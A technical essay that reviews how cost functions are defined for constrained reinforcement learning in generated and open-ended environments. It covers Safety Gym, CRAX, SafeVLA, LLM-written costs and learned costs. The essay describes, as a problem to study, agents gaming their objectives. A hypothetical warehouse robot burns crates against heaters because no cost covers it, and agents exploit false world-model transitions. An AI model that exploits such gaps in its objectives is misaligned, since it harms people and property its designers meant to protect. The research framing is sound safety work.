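# Defining cost functions for reinforcement learning in generated and open-ended environments

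## Cost signals, generated environments and the problem they pose together

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores how the task is going. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward. The reward normally measures little besides the task. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for each parcel it delivers has no reason to slow down for a toddler, because its reward doesn't account for the toddler's safety.

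In constrained reinforcement learning (RL), an agent maximizes reward while keeping a second number, the cost, which measures harm, under a limit. In the standard benchmarks, a designer decides in advance what counts as harm, for a short list of objects that the same designer placed in the environment. Other RL research trains agents in environments that programs and neural networks generate in bulk and that no designer has looked at. These environments can contain harms for which nobody wrote a cost, and constrained RL in its usual form does not protect against them.

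### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an RL problem, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

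$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big].$$

Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, T is the last step of the episode, and d is the cost budget. The expectation is an average over the episodes the policy produces. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this formalism as the standard one for agents that must stay safe while they learn. Some versions differ in detail. The one in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), for instance, discounts later steps, so that a harm far in the future weighs less than one now.

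The budget limits only the average cost across episodes. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode meets a budget of 25, and so does one that incurs nothing in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. Designers who care about the difference can limit the probability of an episode with a very high cost, the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes, or the expected cost in each state separately.

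Ray and colleagues object to combining reward and cost into one number by subtracting a penalty, because nobody can work out the right size of penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent does harm, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed penalty that produces safe behaviour by the end of training also does not determine how much harm the agent does during training. They add that safety tends to have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further does not make a system usefully safer, and the budget marks that point.

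### The Lagrangian method

Most RL algorithms maximise a single quantity and have no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian method, which is older than RL and comes from constrained optimisation, folds the condition into the quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier λ is a price in units of reward for each unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning: From First Principles to Reasoning Models*, a 2026 textbook, describes it as a price that the algorithm learns as it goes. Training alternates between the policy and the price:

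1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates J_r and J_c from them.
2. The algorithm adjusts the policy a little in the direction that raises J_r − λJ_c.
3. It resets the price to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small learning rate, and starts again.

Suppose d = 25, η = 0.01 and λ starts at 0. The first batch averages a cost of 60 per episode, so λ rises to 0.35. The second averages 45, and λ rises to 0.55. Each unsafe step now lowers the agent's reward by about half a point, so the agent learns to take fewer of them. If the third batch averages 10, λ falls to 0.40. This is the idealised form. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on safety for multiple agents, notes that practical algorithms use sampled estimates and may change the objective or the timing of the updates.

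A known weakness of this method is that the penalty weight reflects violations accumulated over past batches, so it can stay high after the agent has become safe. This makes the agent overly cautious until the weight falls so far that the agent starts violating the constraint again. One remedy from control engineering adds terms for the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and shows that the earlier update rules are special cases of its own.

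All of these mechanisms act only on c_t. If the agent breaks something and c_t stays at 0, then J_c and λ do not change, and the policy update does not penalize the breakage. A better controller for λ cannot fix this. A suitable cost function can express a vast range of safety requirements, but the person writing it can only include the ones they know about.

### How Safety Gym builds a cost

The 2019 proposal came with Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments whose way of producing a cost has become the usual one. A robot moves about a cluttered floor and must reach a series of goal positions, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target. The robot is a simple point that turns and drives, a wheeled car, or a four-legged machine named Doggo. Each pairing of robot and task has three difficulty levels. The easiest level has no unsafe elements, which leaves 18 environments for testing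 constrained methods.

Unsafe elements come in five kinds. There are circles on the floor that the robot must not enter, fragile vases that it must not touch or move, rigid pillars, buttons that are wrong to press, and gremlins, which are moving objects to keep clear of. (Safety Gym's own name for the floor circles is "hazards". In what follows the word keeps its wider sense from systems engineering, a circumstance that leads to harm, and the circles are danger zones.)

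At every step, the simulator checks for unsafe interactions and by default reports a 1 for each kind that has occurred and a 0 for each kind that hasn't. It also reports an aggregate, which Ray and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments whenever anything unsafe happened, so a robot that hits a vase and a gremlin in the same step gets the same aggregate as one that hits only the vase. These signals don't measure how bad a contact was.

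The software supplies costs but leaves the budget to the system's designer. The experiments used a budget of d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent could meet it while doing something unsafe in one step out of forty. The cost rate measures harm during training as well as at the end. It is the total cost of a training run divided by its total number of steps, so a run whose average episode met the budget has a cost rate of at most 0.025. The constrained agents mostly kept near the budget but earned much less reward as a result.

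Safety Gym moves the danger zones, vases and goal at the start of every episode, so an agent that memorised one safe path would soon run into something. This makes it a generated environment in a limited sense. But the kinds of things that can go wrong stay the same from one episode to the next, and the robot's sensors are built around them. Each simulated lidar sensor detects only one kind of object, so a robot in an environment with vases has, in effect, a vase detector.

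The benchmark's middle-grade environments for the goal task, named Goal1, each contain a vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost. The middle-grade box-pushing environments each contain a pillar that it can hit on the same terms. In the harder grade, hitting the vases and pillars does incur a cost. Leaving the cost out of the middle grade is deliberate and does no damage in a simulator, but the agent can't distinguish it from an oversight, because it would receive exactly the same signals if the designer had meant to protect the vase and forgotten.

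Ray, Achiam and Amodei discuss the criticism that constrained RL only moves the difficulty from writing a correct reward to writing a correct cost. They also acknowledge research that avoids hand-written specifications because these tend to leave out some unsafe behaviour. They answer that constraints can be combined with costs learned from human data.

Safety Gym is outdated because the software linking it to its physics simulator lost support after 2021. Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium to replace it, with more robots, multi-agent tasks and better graphics. Safety-Gymnasium keeps the danger zones, vases, pillars and gremlins, and adds speed limits and walls that the agent must not cross, but the designer still has to list these hazards and limits.

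### Generated levels and open-ended training

Procedural generation means making environments with a program instead of by hand. Game developers use it to produce maps, and RL researchers use it so that agents don't master one map and then fail on the next. The program, called a generator, builds one environment, or level, from a set of parameters θ. These might specify the size of a room and the number and positions of obstacles. The designer defines all the possible levels by writing the generator, but sees few of them.

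In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) explain the appeal of generating levels with the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects may lie in any arrangement, some on top of others. Listing every case that matters "could be impractical or impossible", but describing the positions as free parameters is easy. This argument for generating levels is also an argument against listing hazards, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong if the possible arrangements can't be listed.

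Something then has to choose θ. The simplest rule draws it at random, but random levels are often trivial or impossible. A rule that looks for levels where the agent scores worst does no better, since the agent scores worst where nobody could succeed. Many curricula, the rules that decide which levels come next, therefore rely on regret:

$$\text{regret}(\theta) = V^{\theta}(\pi^{*}) - V^{\theta}(\pi).$$

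V^θ(π) is the agent's expected return in level θ, which is its total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. V^θ(π*) is the return of the best possible policy in that level, and regret is the difference between the two. If the best possible return is 10, an agent that scores 9 has a regret of 1 and an agent that scores 2 has a regret of 8. No policy can earn any return in an impossible level, so its regret is 0 and the curriculum leaves it out. Levels with high regret can be solved, but the agent has not yet solved them.

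Practical methods estimate regret because the best policy is unknown. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. A common estimate uses the highest return the agent has reached in a level in place of the best possible return. Prioritized Level Replay stores levels with high estimated regret, and at each episode either replays one or samples a new level. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving an object, and keeps the edited versions that turn out to be hard. In all of these methods the return is a sum of rewards, so cost does not affect the choice of level unless someone adds it.

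Training becomes open-ended when new levels or tasks keep arriving and there is no final goal. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved obstacle courses alongside the two-legged walkers that solve them, and moved walkers between courses when they did better on a new one. Dennis and colleagues followed with PAIRED, in which a generator learns to build levels where a second agent outscores the one in training, and the gap between their scores is the estimate of regret. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind created XLand, a space of 3D worlds and games in which the training tasks change as the agent improves. After 700,000 games, their agent could play Capture the Flag without having played it before.

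### Generated worlds in 2025 and 2026

Those generators assemble ready-made pieces such as stumps, walls and coloured blocks. Researchers have since begun to train agents inside world models, neural networks that produce the next video frame from the scene so far and the agent's action. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an early case. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games from the screen, practised in city scenes generated by the world model Genie 3. Most of its tasks involved navigating to objects, such as a lollipop in a candy store. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold for success. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes the agent had not trained on.

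Gemini's score rewards completing the task and not wasting actions. There is no separate cost, and it would be hard to add one the way Safety Gym does. Safety Gym's code can check whether the robot is touching a vase because the simulator tracks the position of both. A world like Genie 3 outputs pixels, with no underlying record of objects and contacts that a cost function could use.

In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the successor to Genie 3 on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, in *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, the new model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes and lets users add people or objects by typing while the simulation runs, and DeepMind sees such "infinitely variable simulations" as training environments for robots and agents. Waymo has already adapted Genie 3 so that its robotaxis can practise driving in rare and dangerous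 traffic, The News International reported in *Waymo trains robotaxis in virtual cities using DeepMind’s Genie 3*. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) describes an engine that turns one physical task into many simulated worlds.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that world models can also invent plausible but false transitions, which the agent then learns to exploit. These errors can add or remove dangers, so a generated kitchen may contain a hazard that no real kitchen has or lack one that every real kitchen has.

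Other groups keep a conventional simulator beneath the generated images. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a game engine stores the state of the world and applies its rules, and a neural network only draws the picture, so code can still check who touched what. New worlds are written as code, and more can be added as the agents improve. Language-model agents also train in generated environments, often made of text and software tools. *GenEnv* (2025) trains the simulator along with the agent so that the difficulty keeps pace with the agent's ability. It raised accuracy on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, from 14.2% to 54.5%. *Agent-World* (2026) found that agents do better the more environments its system synthesises, which gives developers a reason to generate more environments than anyone will inspect.

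### What can vary from one level to the next

How badly a written cost fares depends on what the generator changes. Four things can vary, and they are easy to run together.

Within any one of its environments, Safety Gym varies only the layout, meaning where objects are. A written cost function still works because the rule "touching a vase costs 1" applies wherever the vase stands.

The task is what the agent earns reward for. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues distinguish it from the level and note that earlier regret-based curricula changed the level while the task stayed fixed. XLand varies both. A change of task need not invalidate a written cost either, since a vase is fragile whatever the robot is fetching. Ray, Achiam and Amodei conjecture that learned costs will also carry over between tasks. But a new task may send the agent into parts of a level it previously had no reason to visit,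 and a gap in the cost function that was harmless before may start to matter.

Dynamics are the rules that determine what actions do. Stooke and colleagues kept them fixed in XLand, where players always move the same way, their gadgets always work the same way, and objects have similar physical properties. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) dropped this restriction in the second version by introducing production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition holds, the sphere and the cube vanish and the new objects appear. A task can hide some or all of its rules from the player, who has to discover them by experiment. With these rules, the space contains more than 10^40 tasks. When dynamics vary, the same push can be harmless in one level and destructive in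 the next, so a cost that depends only on the push will be wrong in one of them.

Finally, the kinds of hazard can vary. Safety Gym allows this only between environments, and only among its five kinds. The Safety Gym paper suggests testing adaptation by training an agent in a middle-difficulty environment and moving it to a harder one, where the safety requirements differ. This is a fair test of whether an agent can adjust to new costs, but someone has already written those costs. A generator with a large stock of objects, or a world model that has learned the look and physics of ordinary places, comes with no list of hazards and their costs.

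### A warehouse with crates, vases and heaters

Suppose a generator builds warehouses, with parameters θ that set the size of the floor and the number and position of crates, vases and heaters. A robot does various tasks there. In its current task, it clears crates from an aisle and earns a reward of 1 for each crate it removes. The designer considered breakages and wrote a cost function with one rule, which assigns a cost of 1 for touching a vase. The crates are there for the robot to move, and the heaters are there because warehouses have them. Nobody foresaw that a crate would burn if the robot pushed it against a heater.

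Compare two policies in a level where heaters line the nearest wall. The first takes each crate the long way round to a storage bay. It clears 8 crates per episode and brushes against a vase once. The second pushes the crates straight to the wall. It clears 10, touches no vase, and sets fire to three crates. With a budget of d = 2, both policies are acceptable, and the second ranks higher under the CMDP because it has more reward and less cost. The Lagrangian method will not correct this, since a cost of 0 is under budget and the multiplier λ only falls. A regret-based curriculum worsens the problem. A robot that follows the first policy has a regret of at least 2 in this level, so the curriculum tends to keep selecting levels with heaters along the wall until the robot learns to push crates there.

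Once somebody has seen the fire, fixing the cost function takes one more line of code, but foreseeing the fire is hard. The harm comes from the crate and the heater together, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of objects. Ten kinds of object form 45 pairs and a hundred kinds form 4,950, not counting larger groups or the different things a robot might do with each. Most pairs are harmless, and the designer would have to find the few harmful ones in levels that the generator has not yet built.

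## The case for writing costs into the environment generator

In the warehouse, the objects and the costs were listed separately in the code, and the heaters appeared only in the list of objects. An obvious remedy is to merge the two lists. Whoever adds heaters to the generator already has to write code for their size, weight and heat, and could define their cost in the same place. Every heater in later levels would then have a cost.

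### One rule for each kind of object

Suppose a generator builds levels from K kinds of element, and a programmer writes one cost rule for each kind. The cost in level θ is then

$$c_\theta(s,a) = \sum_{e \in E(\theta)} c_{k(e)}(s,a,e).$$

Here s is the state, a is the action, E(θ) is the list of elements the generator placed in the level, k(e) is the kind of element e, and c_k is the rule for kind k. The programmer writes K rules, one for each kind, and they cover any number of levels because each rule applies wherever an element of its kind appears.

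A written rule of this sort has advantages over a cost that a network learns from examples. It reads contacts and distances from the simulator's own record, so it makes no errors of perception. People can read it and argue about it before training starts. It also needs no labels, which matters a great deal because modern simulators are so fast. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to Safety-Gymnasium that runs on graphics processors at up to about a million steps per second. One training run took 13 minutes to complete 500 million steps. A person judging one step per second, day and night, would need almost 16 years to label that run. A method that relies on human labels therefore has to extrapolate from a small sample, which a written rule avoids.

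CRAX has eight tasks, each in three grades of difficulty, and builds its costs from five types of constraint:

| Constraint | Cost at each step | What changes in the harder grades |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles and danger zones | A fixed amount for touching an obstacle; in a round danger zone, an amount that rises from zero at the edge to a maximum at the centre | There are more of them, in more varied shapes |
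| Speed | A fixed amount above the limit | The limit falls from the speed an unconstrained robot reaches to 75% and then 50% of it |
| Height | An amount that grows as the robot rises above a ceiling | The ceiling drops from 1.30 m to 1.15 m and 1.00 m |
| Contact | A fixed amount for each restricted foot that touches the floor | A six-legged robot must keep two, then three, then four feet up |
| Boundary | A fixed amount outside the permitted area | The area shrinks |

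Some of these costs are graded, so a robot that crosses the edge of a round danger zone incurs a lower cost than one that drives through the middle. The budget is a separate setting, 25 by default. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with the Lagrangian method at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The agents adapted to each budget, but lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

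Exact costs don't guarantee that an agent will learn to respect them. The Lagrangian method stayed within budget in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and grade, but earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. Another method, P3O, did so in eight but went over budget in 29%. Results were worse with camera images, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned a useful policy from them, even though the simulator still computed the cost exactly.

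### Written costs in generated houses

CRAX's arenas contain a few simple shapes, while *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests written costs in environments closer to a home. It starts from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot actions. A robot controlled by such a model might knock down a knife, hit a gas bottle or batter a coffee machine while fetching a cup.

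Their benchmark, Safety-CHORES, draws on 150,000 houses from a program called ProcTHOR and more than 800,000 3D objects. The robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. There are two costs. If n is the number of objects that have shifted or turned by more than a set threshold since the previous step, then

$$c_{\text{object}} = \min(2, n).$$

The robot cost is 1 whenever the robot hits something on a list of objects that could damage it, and 0 otherwise. The group then fine-tuned the model with the Lagrangian method and set the budgets at 20% of the cost that the earlier method FLaRe incurs when it trains for task success alone.

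Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting model accumulated 83.58% less cost than FLaRe, with a task success rate 3.85% higher. The most extreme unsafe behaviour fell to 1/35 of its former level. The improvement persisted in tests with altered lighting, materials and colours across more than 500 generated scenes. Those alterations change how a house looks but not the ways the model can do damage in it.

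This is the best evidence for writing costs into a generator. The simulator's records supply the cost during training, and the trained robot needs only its cameras. One rule about unwanted movement also covers knives, vases and anything else the generator might put on a table, so nobody had to write 800,000 separate rules.

That generality makes the cost crude. Knocking over a cushion incurs the same cost as knocking over a gas bottle, and wrecking a whole shelf in one step incurs no more cost than moving two cups. The rule also compares each step only with the one before, so if the threshold were one centimetre, a robot could slide a vase to the edge of a table nine millimetres per step, and the cost would stay at zero until the vase fell.

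According to the *SafeVLA* project page, a later version of the benchmark targets more specific hazards: corners, blind spots, fragile collections, critical points and dangerous equipment. *ShieldVLA* (2026), another method for training household robots, reuses the generated scenes and these five components. Once someone has written down a benchmark's hazards, other groups can adopt them with little extra work.

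### Language models as authors of cost functions

If writing the rules is tedious, a language model can do it. In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe a system they believe is the first to design costs this way. Its prompt contains a description of the task, the safety requirement, and the code of the existing reward and cost functions. The language model drafts several cost functions, and the researchers add some rough ones. A syntax check removes code that won't run, and a human reviewer removes functions that contradict the safety requirement.

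The system then trains an agent briefly with each surviving function and scores the results with a scoring function that the language model also wrote. It blends the functions in proportion to their scores, gives the blend back to the language model as a starting point, and repeats. With full-length trials, the process took 1.6 times as long as training an ordinary agent. Stopping each trial early reduced this to about 1.1 times.

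In Wang and colleagues' test, an ordinary agent entered danger areas at a rate of 0.220 per episode. With the best generated cost, the rate fell to zero and the agent still reached its goal every time. But they fixed the positions of the danger areas to make the cost functions easier to interpret, so the experiment shows that a language model can write a good cost for one layout and gives little evidence that it can do so for thousands of layouts. The system also adds the cost to the reward as a penalty, with no separate budget. Wang and colleagues keep the human reviewer because the language model often fails to account for every requirement.

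A more recent system makes its cost functions too strict on purpose. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, deal with robots that learn from recordings instead of by acting. Such recordings rarely contain accidents, since people step in before the crash. A state just before a collision therefore looks safe in the data, even if the robot is moving too fast to stop. The system, PROCO, produces its cost function as follows:

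1. The researchers give a language model the safety rule in plain English and an explanation of the numbers in the robot's observation. They ask for a Python function, `get_cost`, that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one, and they ask it to count near misses as unsafe.
2. A program runs the function on 100 recorded unsafe samples. It should flag all of them.
3. The program runs it on the safe recordings. It should flag between 10% and 30% of these as well.
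4. If either check fails, the language model receives the percentage and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

In one box-pushing task, the robot had to stay at least 0.3 metres from danger zones and avoid touching pillars. Its radar gives a reading of (3 − d)/3 for an object d metres away, so 0.3 metres corresponds to 0.90. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, first wrote a function with thresholds of 0.90 for danger zones and 0.85 for pillars, which flagged only 2% of the safe samples. After receiving this result, the model lowered the thresholds to 0.80 and 0.75, which flagged 40%. Its third attempt used 0.85 and 0.80, which correspond to distances of 0.45 and 0.60 metres.

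PROCO also learns to predict the robot's movements. It uses these predictions to simulate what would happen just after a recorded moment, then applies `get_cost` to the simulated states. This produces examples of accidents, which the recordings lack. Because `get_cost` already flags near misses, PROCO doesn't have to predict far ahead, where its errors would build up. In the main experiments, it predicted one step ahead.

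Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, adding PROCO to three existing algorithms. On recordings with the unsafe data removed, one of these algorithms, FISOR, was safe on none of the tasks alone and on 15 with PROCO. Its average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, where anything up to 1 counts as safe. Without the feedback rounds, the average cost was 1.45. But average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and much of the added safety therefore came from robots that achieved far less. The comparison is a little unfair to PROCO because FISOR alone got its higher reward by breaking the rules, but 0.14 is still low.

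In both systems, people supplied the safety requirement and the language model turned it into code. PROCO's checks can't reveal a missing requirement, because the 100 unsafe samples contain only violations that somebody has already recognised. The box-pushing robot had a separate radar for the box, but none of the three versions of `get_cost` used it. This was correct given the prompt, which didn't mention the box doing any harm.

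### Searching for a better cost

Even a cost that is defined on the right hazard can be a poor training signal. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested the Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to enforce the limit at every update, in Safety Gym. Both algorithms had a cost budget of zero, and both kept violating it. A cost that appears only after a violation gives little warning, so they tried adding a cost for every step the robot took towards an obstacle. This nearly eliminated violations under the Lagrangian method at an acceptable reward, while under CPO it eliminated them but badly reduced the reward.

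He, Zhao and Liu therefore automated the search for a second cost to add to the written one. A network with 41 parameters computes this second cost from the lidar readings for the objects that the robot must avoid. The search began with 50 random networks. For each network, they trained agents with both algorithms. They then kept the 10% of networks whose agents broke the original rule least often, and made random changes to them to produce the next population.

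All of this took place in one environment, where a simple robot drove to goals and avoided danger zones. The researchers then tested the winning cost in environments where the robot had to push a box or avoid pillars, and on two other robots, a car and the four-legged Doggo. By the end of training, violations had fallen to zero in every case except Doggo under CPO, which failed to learn the task with or without the extra cost. Rewards were lower than with the written cost alone.

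The winning network penalized the robot for being near a danger zone as well as inside it. A large enough hand-set safety margin also stopped the violations, but with less reward. The search had therefore found a well-chosen margin, which also worked for other tasks, obstacles and robots.

However, the search can only add a margin around objects the designer has already listed. It ranks every candidate cost by the original written cost and gives each candidate lidar readings only for those objects, so if the designer forgot the vases, the search would not add them. He and colleagues acknowledge that their cost is tied to the features of Safety Gym and suggest repeating the search for each new environment. That is feasible for a few environments, but a generator that keeps producing new ones would need a cost that works without a new search.

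### Generating a cost with each level and task

A generator could instead produce the cost as part of each new problem. The closest existing work generates levels and tasks in pairs. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use grids of rooms containing coloured keys, balls, squares and doors, and write each task as a reward machine, a diagram of stages that the agent must pass through. For the instruction "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine moves from its first stage to its second when the agent is facing a ball. It then reaches the final stage, and gives a reward of 1, when the agent is facing a red square. At every step, a labelling function turns the agent's observation into a list of true statements, such as "the agent is facing a ball" or "a key is next to a square".

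Random pairs of tasks and levels are usually impossible to solve, like an order to open a red door in a level without doors. Agents trained on them solved almost none of the problems in a large test set. The group's method, ATLAS, applies the replay and editing used in earlier regret-based curricula to both the task and the level. For example, it may add a stage to the task, or make an easier problem from an unfinished attempt by setting the stage the agent reached as the new goal. Agents trained with ATLAS did far better than those trained on random pairs.

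Adding a cost would turn the pair into a triple, and much of what this requires already exists. One type of statement is that one object is next to another, so a warehouse version could assign a cost of 1 to the statement "a crate is next to a heater". The agent already receives its task as a diagram and could receive its costs in the same form.

The labelling function would have to change, however, because it uses only the agent's five-by-five-cell view and would miss a crate burning behind the robot. The regret estimate would need work too. If the highest return so far on a problem came from an episode that went over budget, the curriculum would keep training the agent to match that return. A triple is also useful only if some policy can finish the task within the budget. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that guaranteeing a solvable pair may already require solving it during generation,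 and a budget makes that guarantee harder.

None of this determines which statements should carry a cost. Choosing them at random might train an agent to follow whatever restrictions it receives, which would be useful, but it wouldn't reveal that crates burn. Even in this simple grid world, with four types of object, six colours and three door states, there are 49 ways to describe an object if colour or state can be left open, and more than a thousand statements about one object being next to another.

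### Harm from combinations

The formula at the start of this case adds up one rule per element, so it misses the fire in the warehouse, which neither the crate's rule nor the heater's covers. Twenty kinds of element also form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples that might interact. A programmer who has written all 20 single-element rules has covered about 1.5% of the combinations of one to three elements.

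Benchmarks tend to avoid this problem by leaving out the interactions. In CRAX's pushing task, only contact between the robot and a hazard has a cost, and the block passes through the hazards freely. This simplification is sensible for comparing algorithms, but in a warehouse the load a robot is moving often causes the damage.

Defenders of written costs can reasonably reply that designers can write rules about outcomes instead of objects. One rule that adds a cost whenever anything is on fire covers the crate and the heater, and every other pair of objects that could start a fire. The object rule in Safety-CHORES already works this way, since it adds a cost for movement whatever the cause. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, sorts its risks into 13 categories, including excessive force and unsafe closeness to heat. Its tasks set matching limits, such as a maximum contact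 force or a minimum distance from fragile objects. Thirteen categories are much easier to review than 1,350 combinations. A heat rule that applied to the load as well as the robot would have caught the burning crates.

A hand-built simulator can also produce only a limited number of surprises. A crate can catch fire only if somebody programmed fire, and that programmer could have added a cost for it at the same time. The production rules in the second version of XLand are just as explicit, so a designer could attach a cost to each rule that destroys something valuable.

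This reply answers much of the counting argument, but it doesn't cover two types of harm. The first type follows from ordinary physics without any special code. A robot that parks a crate in front of a fire exit triggers no rule about fire, force or breakage. The second type never happens in the simulator, so no written cost can penalize it. If the simulated heater gives off no heat, for example, the robot can learn to leave crates against it, a habit that could start a fire in a real building.

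Language models might help with the list itself. Twenty kinds of element make 1,330 pairs and triples. PROCO's ten rounds of writing and checking took 12 minutes, so at one round per combination, covering them all would take a little over a day, or less if run in parallel. A thousand kinds, a modest number for a stock of 800,000 objects, would make about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, and a language model would have to predict which ones were worth checking. Neither E2CFD nor PROCO tests whether a language model can find harmful combinations that no person has mentioned. Testing this would teach us more about generated environments than another improvement on Safety Gym's familiar hazards.

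### Worlds without a list of objects

Every written cost so far depends on a record of what is in the world. Safety-CHORES compares object positions between steps, CRAX measures the distance to each danger zone, and PROCO's functions use a radar that responds to one kind of object. Neural world models such as Genie 3 and Genie 4 have no such record. If a user adds a heater to a Genie 4 scene by typing, the request is still available, but a cost function cannot look up the heater's position or check whether a crate has touched it.

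Better image recognition would recover only some of this information. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact with other objects uncertain. A heater that is on may look the same as one that is off. Written costs still work in systems like AgentGarten, which keep a game engine beneath the image, but only for the objects and events that the engine tracks.

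*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm inside a video world model, which has no engine to detect collisions, so a learned classifier has to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The classifier learned from 1,500 recorded attempts for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, made in a conventional simulator that could detect contact. The method raised the rate of successful, collision-free attempts by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative on the benchmark's first level. But the classifier estimates only contact with obstacles. Before it could assign a cost to a fire, it would need new examples, and someone would have to decide what counts as harm in them.

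## The case for learning costs from human judgement

People can recognise many harms that they could not have listed in advance. The warehouse designer didn't predict that a crate would burn against a heater, but anyone watching a video of the robot would notice the flames and could label the example for a classifier like SafeDojo's. So instead of listing harms, a designer can show people what the agent does and train a cost model, usually a neural network, to predict what they would call unsafe.

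People can also recognise harms that the simulator leaves out. If crates are stacked against a simulated heater that gives off no heat, a person can still label the scene unsafe because they know that real heaters get hot. A cost model that takes images as input could also work in a world like Genie 4, which keeps no record of objects for code to check.

### The critique of constraints and the reply

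Ray and colleagues turn to learned costs to answer the criticism that constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Alignment here means getting an agent to behave as its user intends.

Techniques for learning a reward from human data can also be used to learn costs, and keeping the two separate may make learning easier. Algorithms that exploit the structure of a problem usually need less data, because they search a narrower set of solutions. Dividing behaviour into things to do and things to avoid is one such structure. This division may also help with transfer to new tasks. A reward learned for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a learned cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building.

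Ray and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. If it holds, it would be very useful in generated environments, where one cost model could serve every task that a level can host. But a learned model of a rule can fail on a new task even when the rule still applies. "Do not strike a human" means the same thing in any factory. A network that learned the rule from recordings of one assembly line has only learned to recognise strikes that look like the ones in those recordings, and a new task may put people and tools in positions that the recordings don't show.

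The reply answers only part of the critique, since people still have to decide what counts as harm and can still be wrong. But they can decide after the agent has acted, and only about situations it reached, which are far fewer than those a generator might build.

### Human intervention in 2017

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested an early form of the idea on three Atari games. A person watched a new agent for about four and a half hours and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe, such as shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, it cut the death rate from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

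They also calculated how much human time the method needs by multiplying the seconds per label, the number of frames per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the classifier must learn from. For Pong this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. But each new example takes more human time to collect as the agent becomes safer. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, and at that rate collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

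### From labels to costs in RLSF

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method that doesn't need anyone to watch the agent in real time. The designer knows the budget but not the cost function. The agent runs its policy for a batch of episodes, and a person or a program labels some of the recordings. The cost model learns from all the labels so far. The Lagrangian method then updates the policy, using the model's costs in place of the true ones, and the cycle repeats.

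The evaluator sees a whole episode and then labels each segment of k steps as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The labels are binary because people are less consistent when they give numbers.

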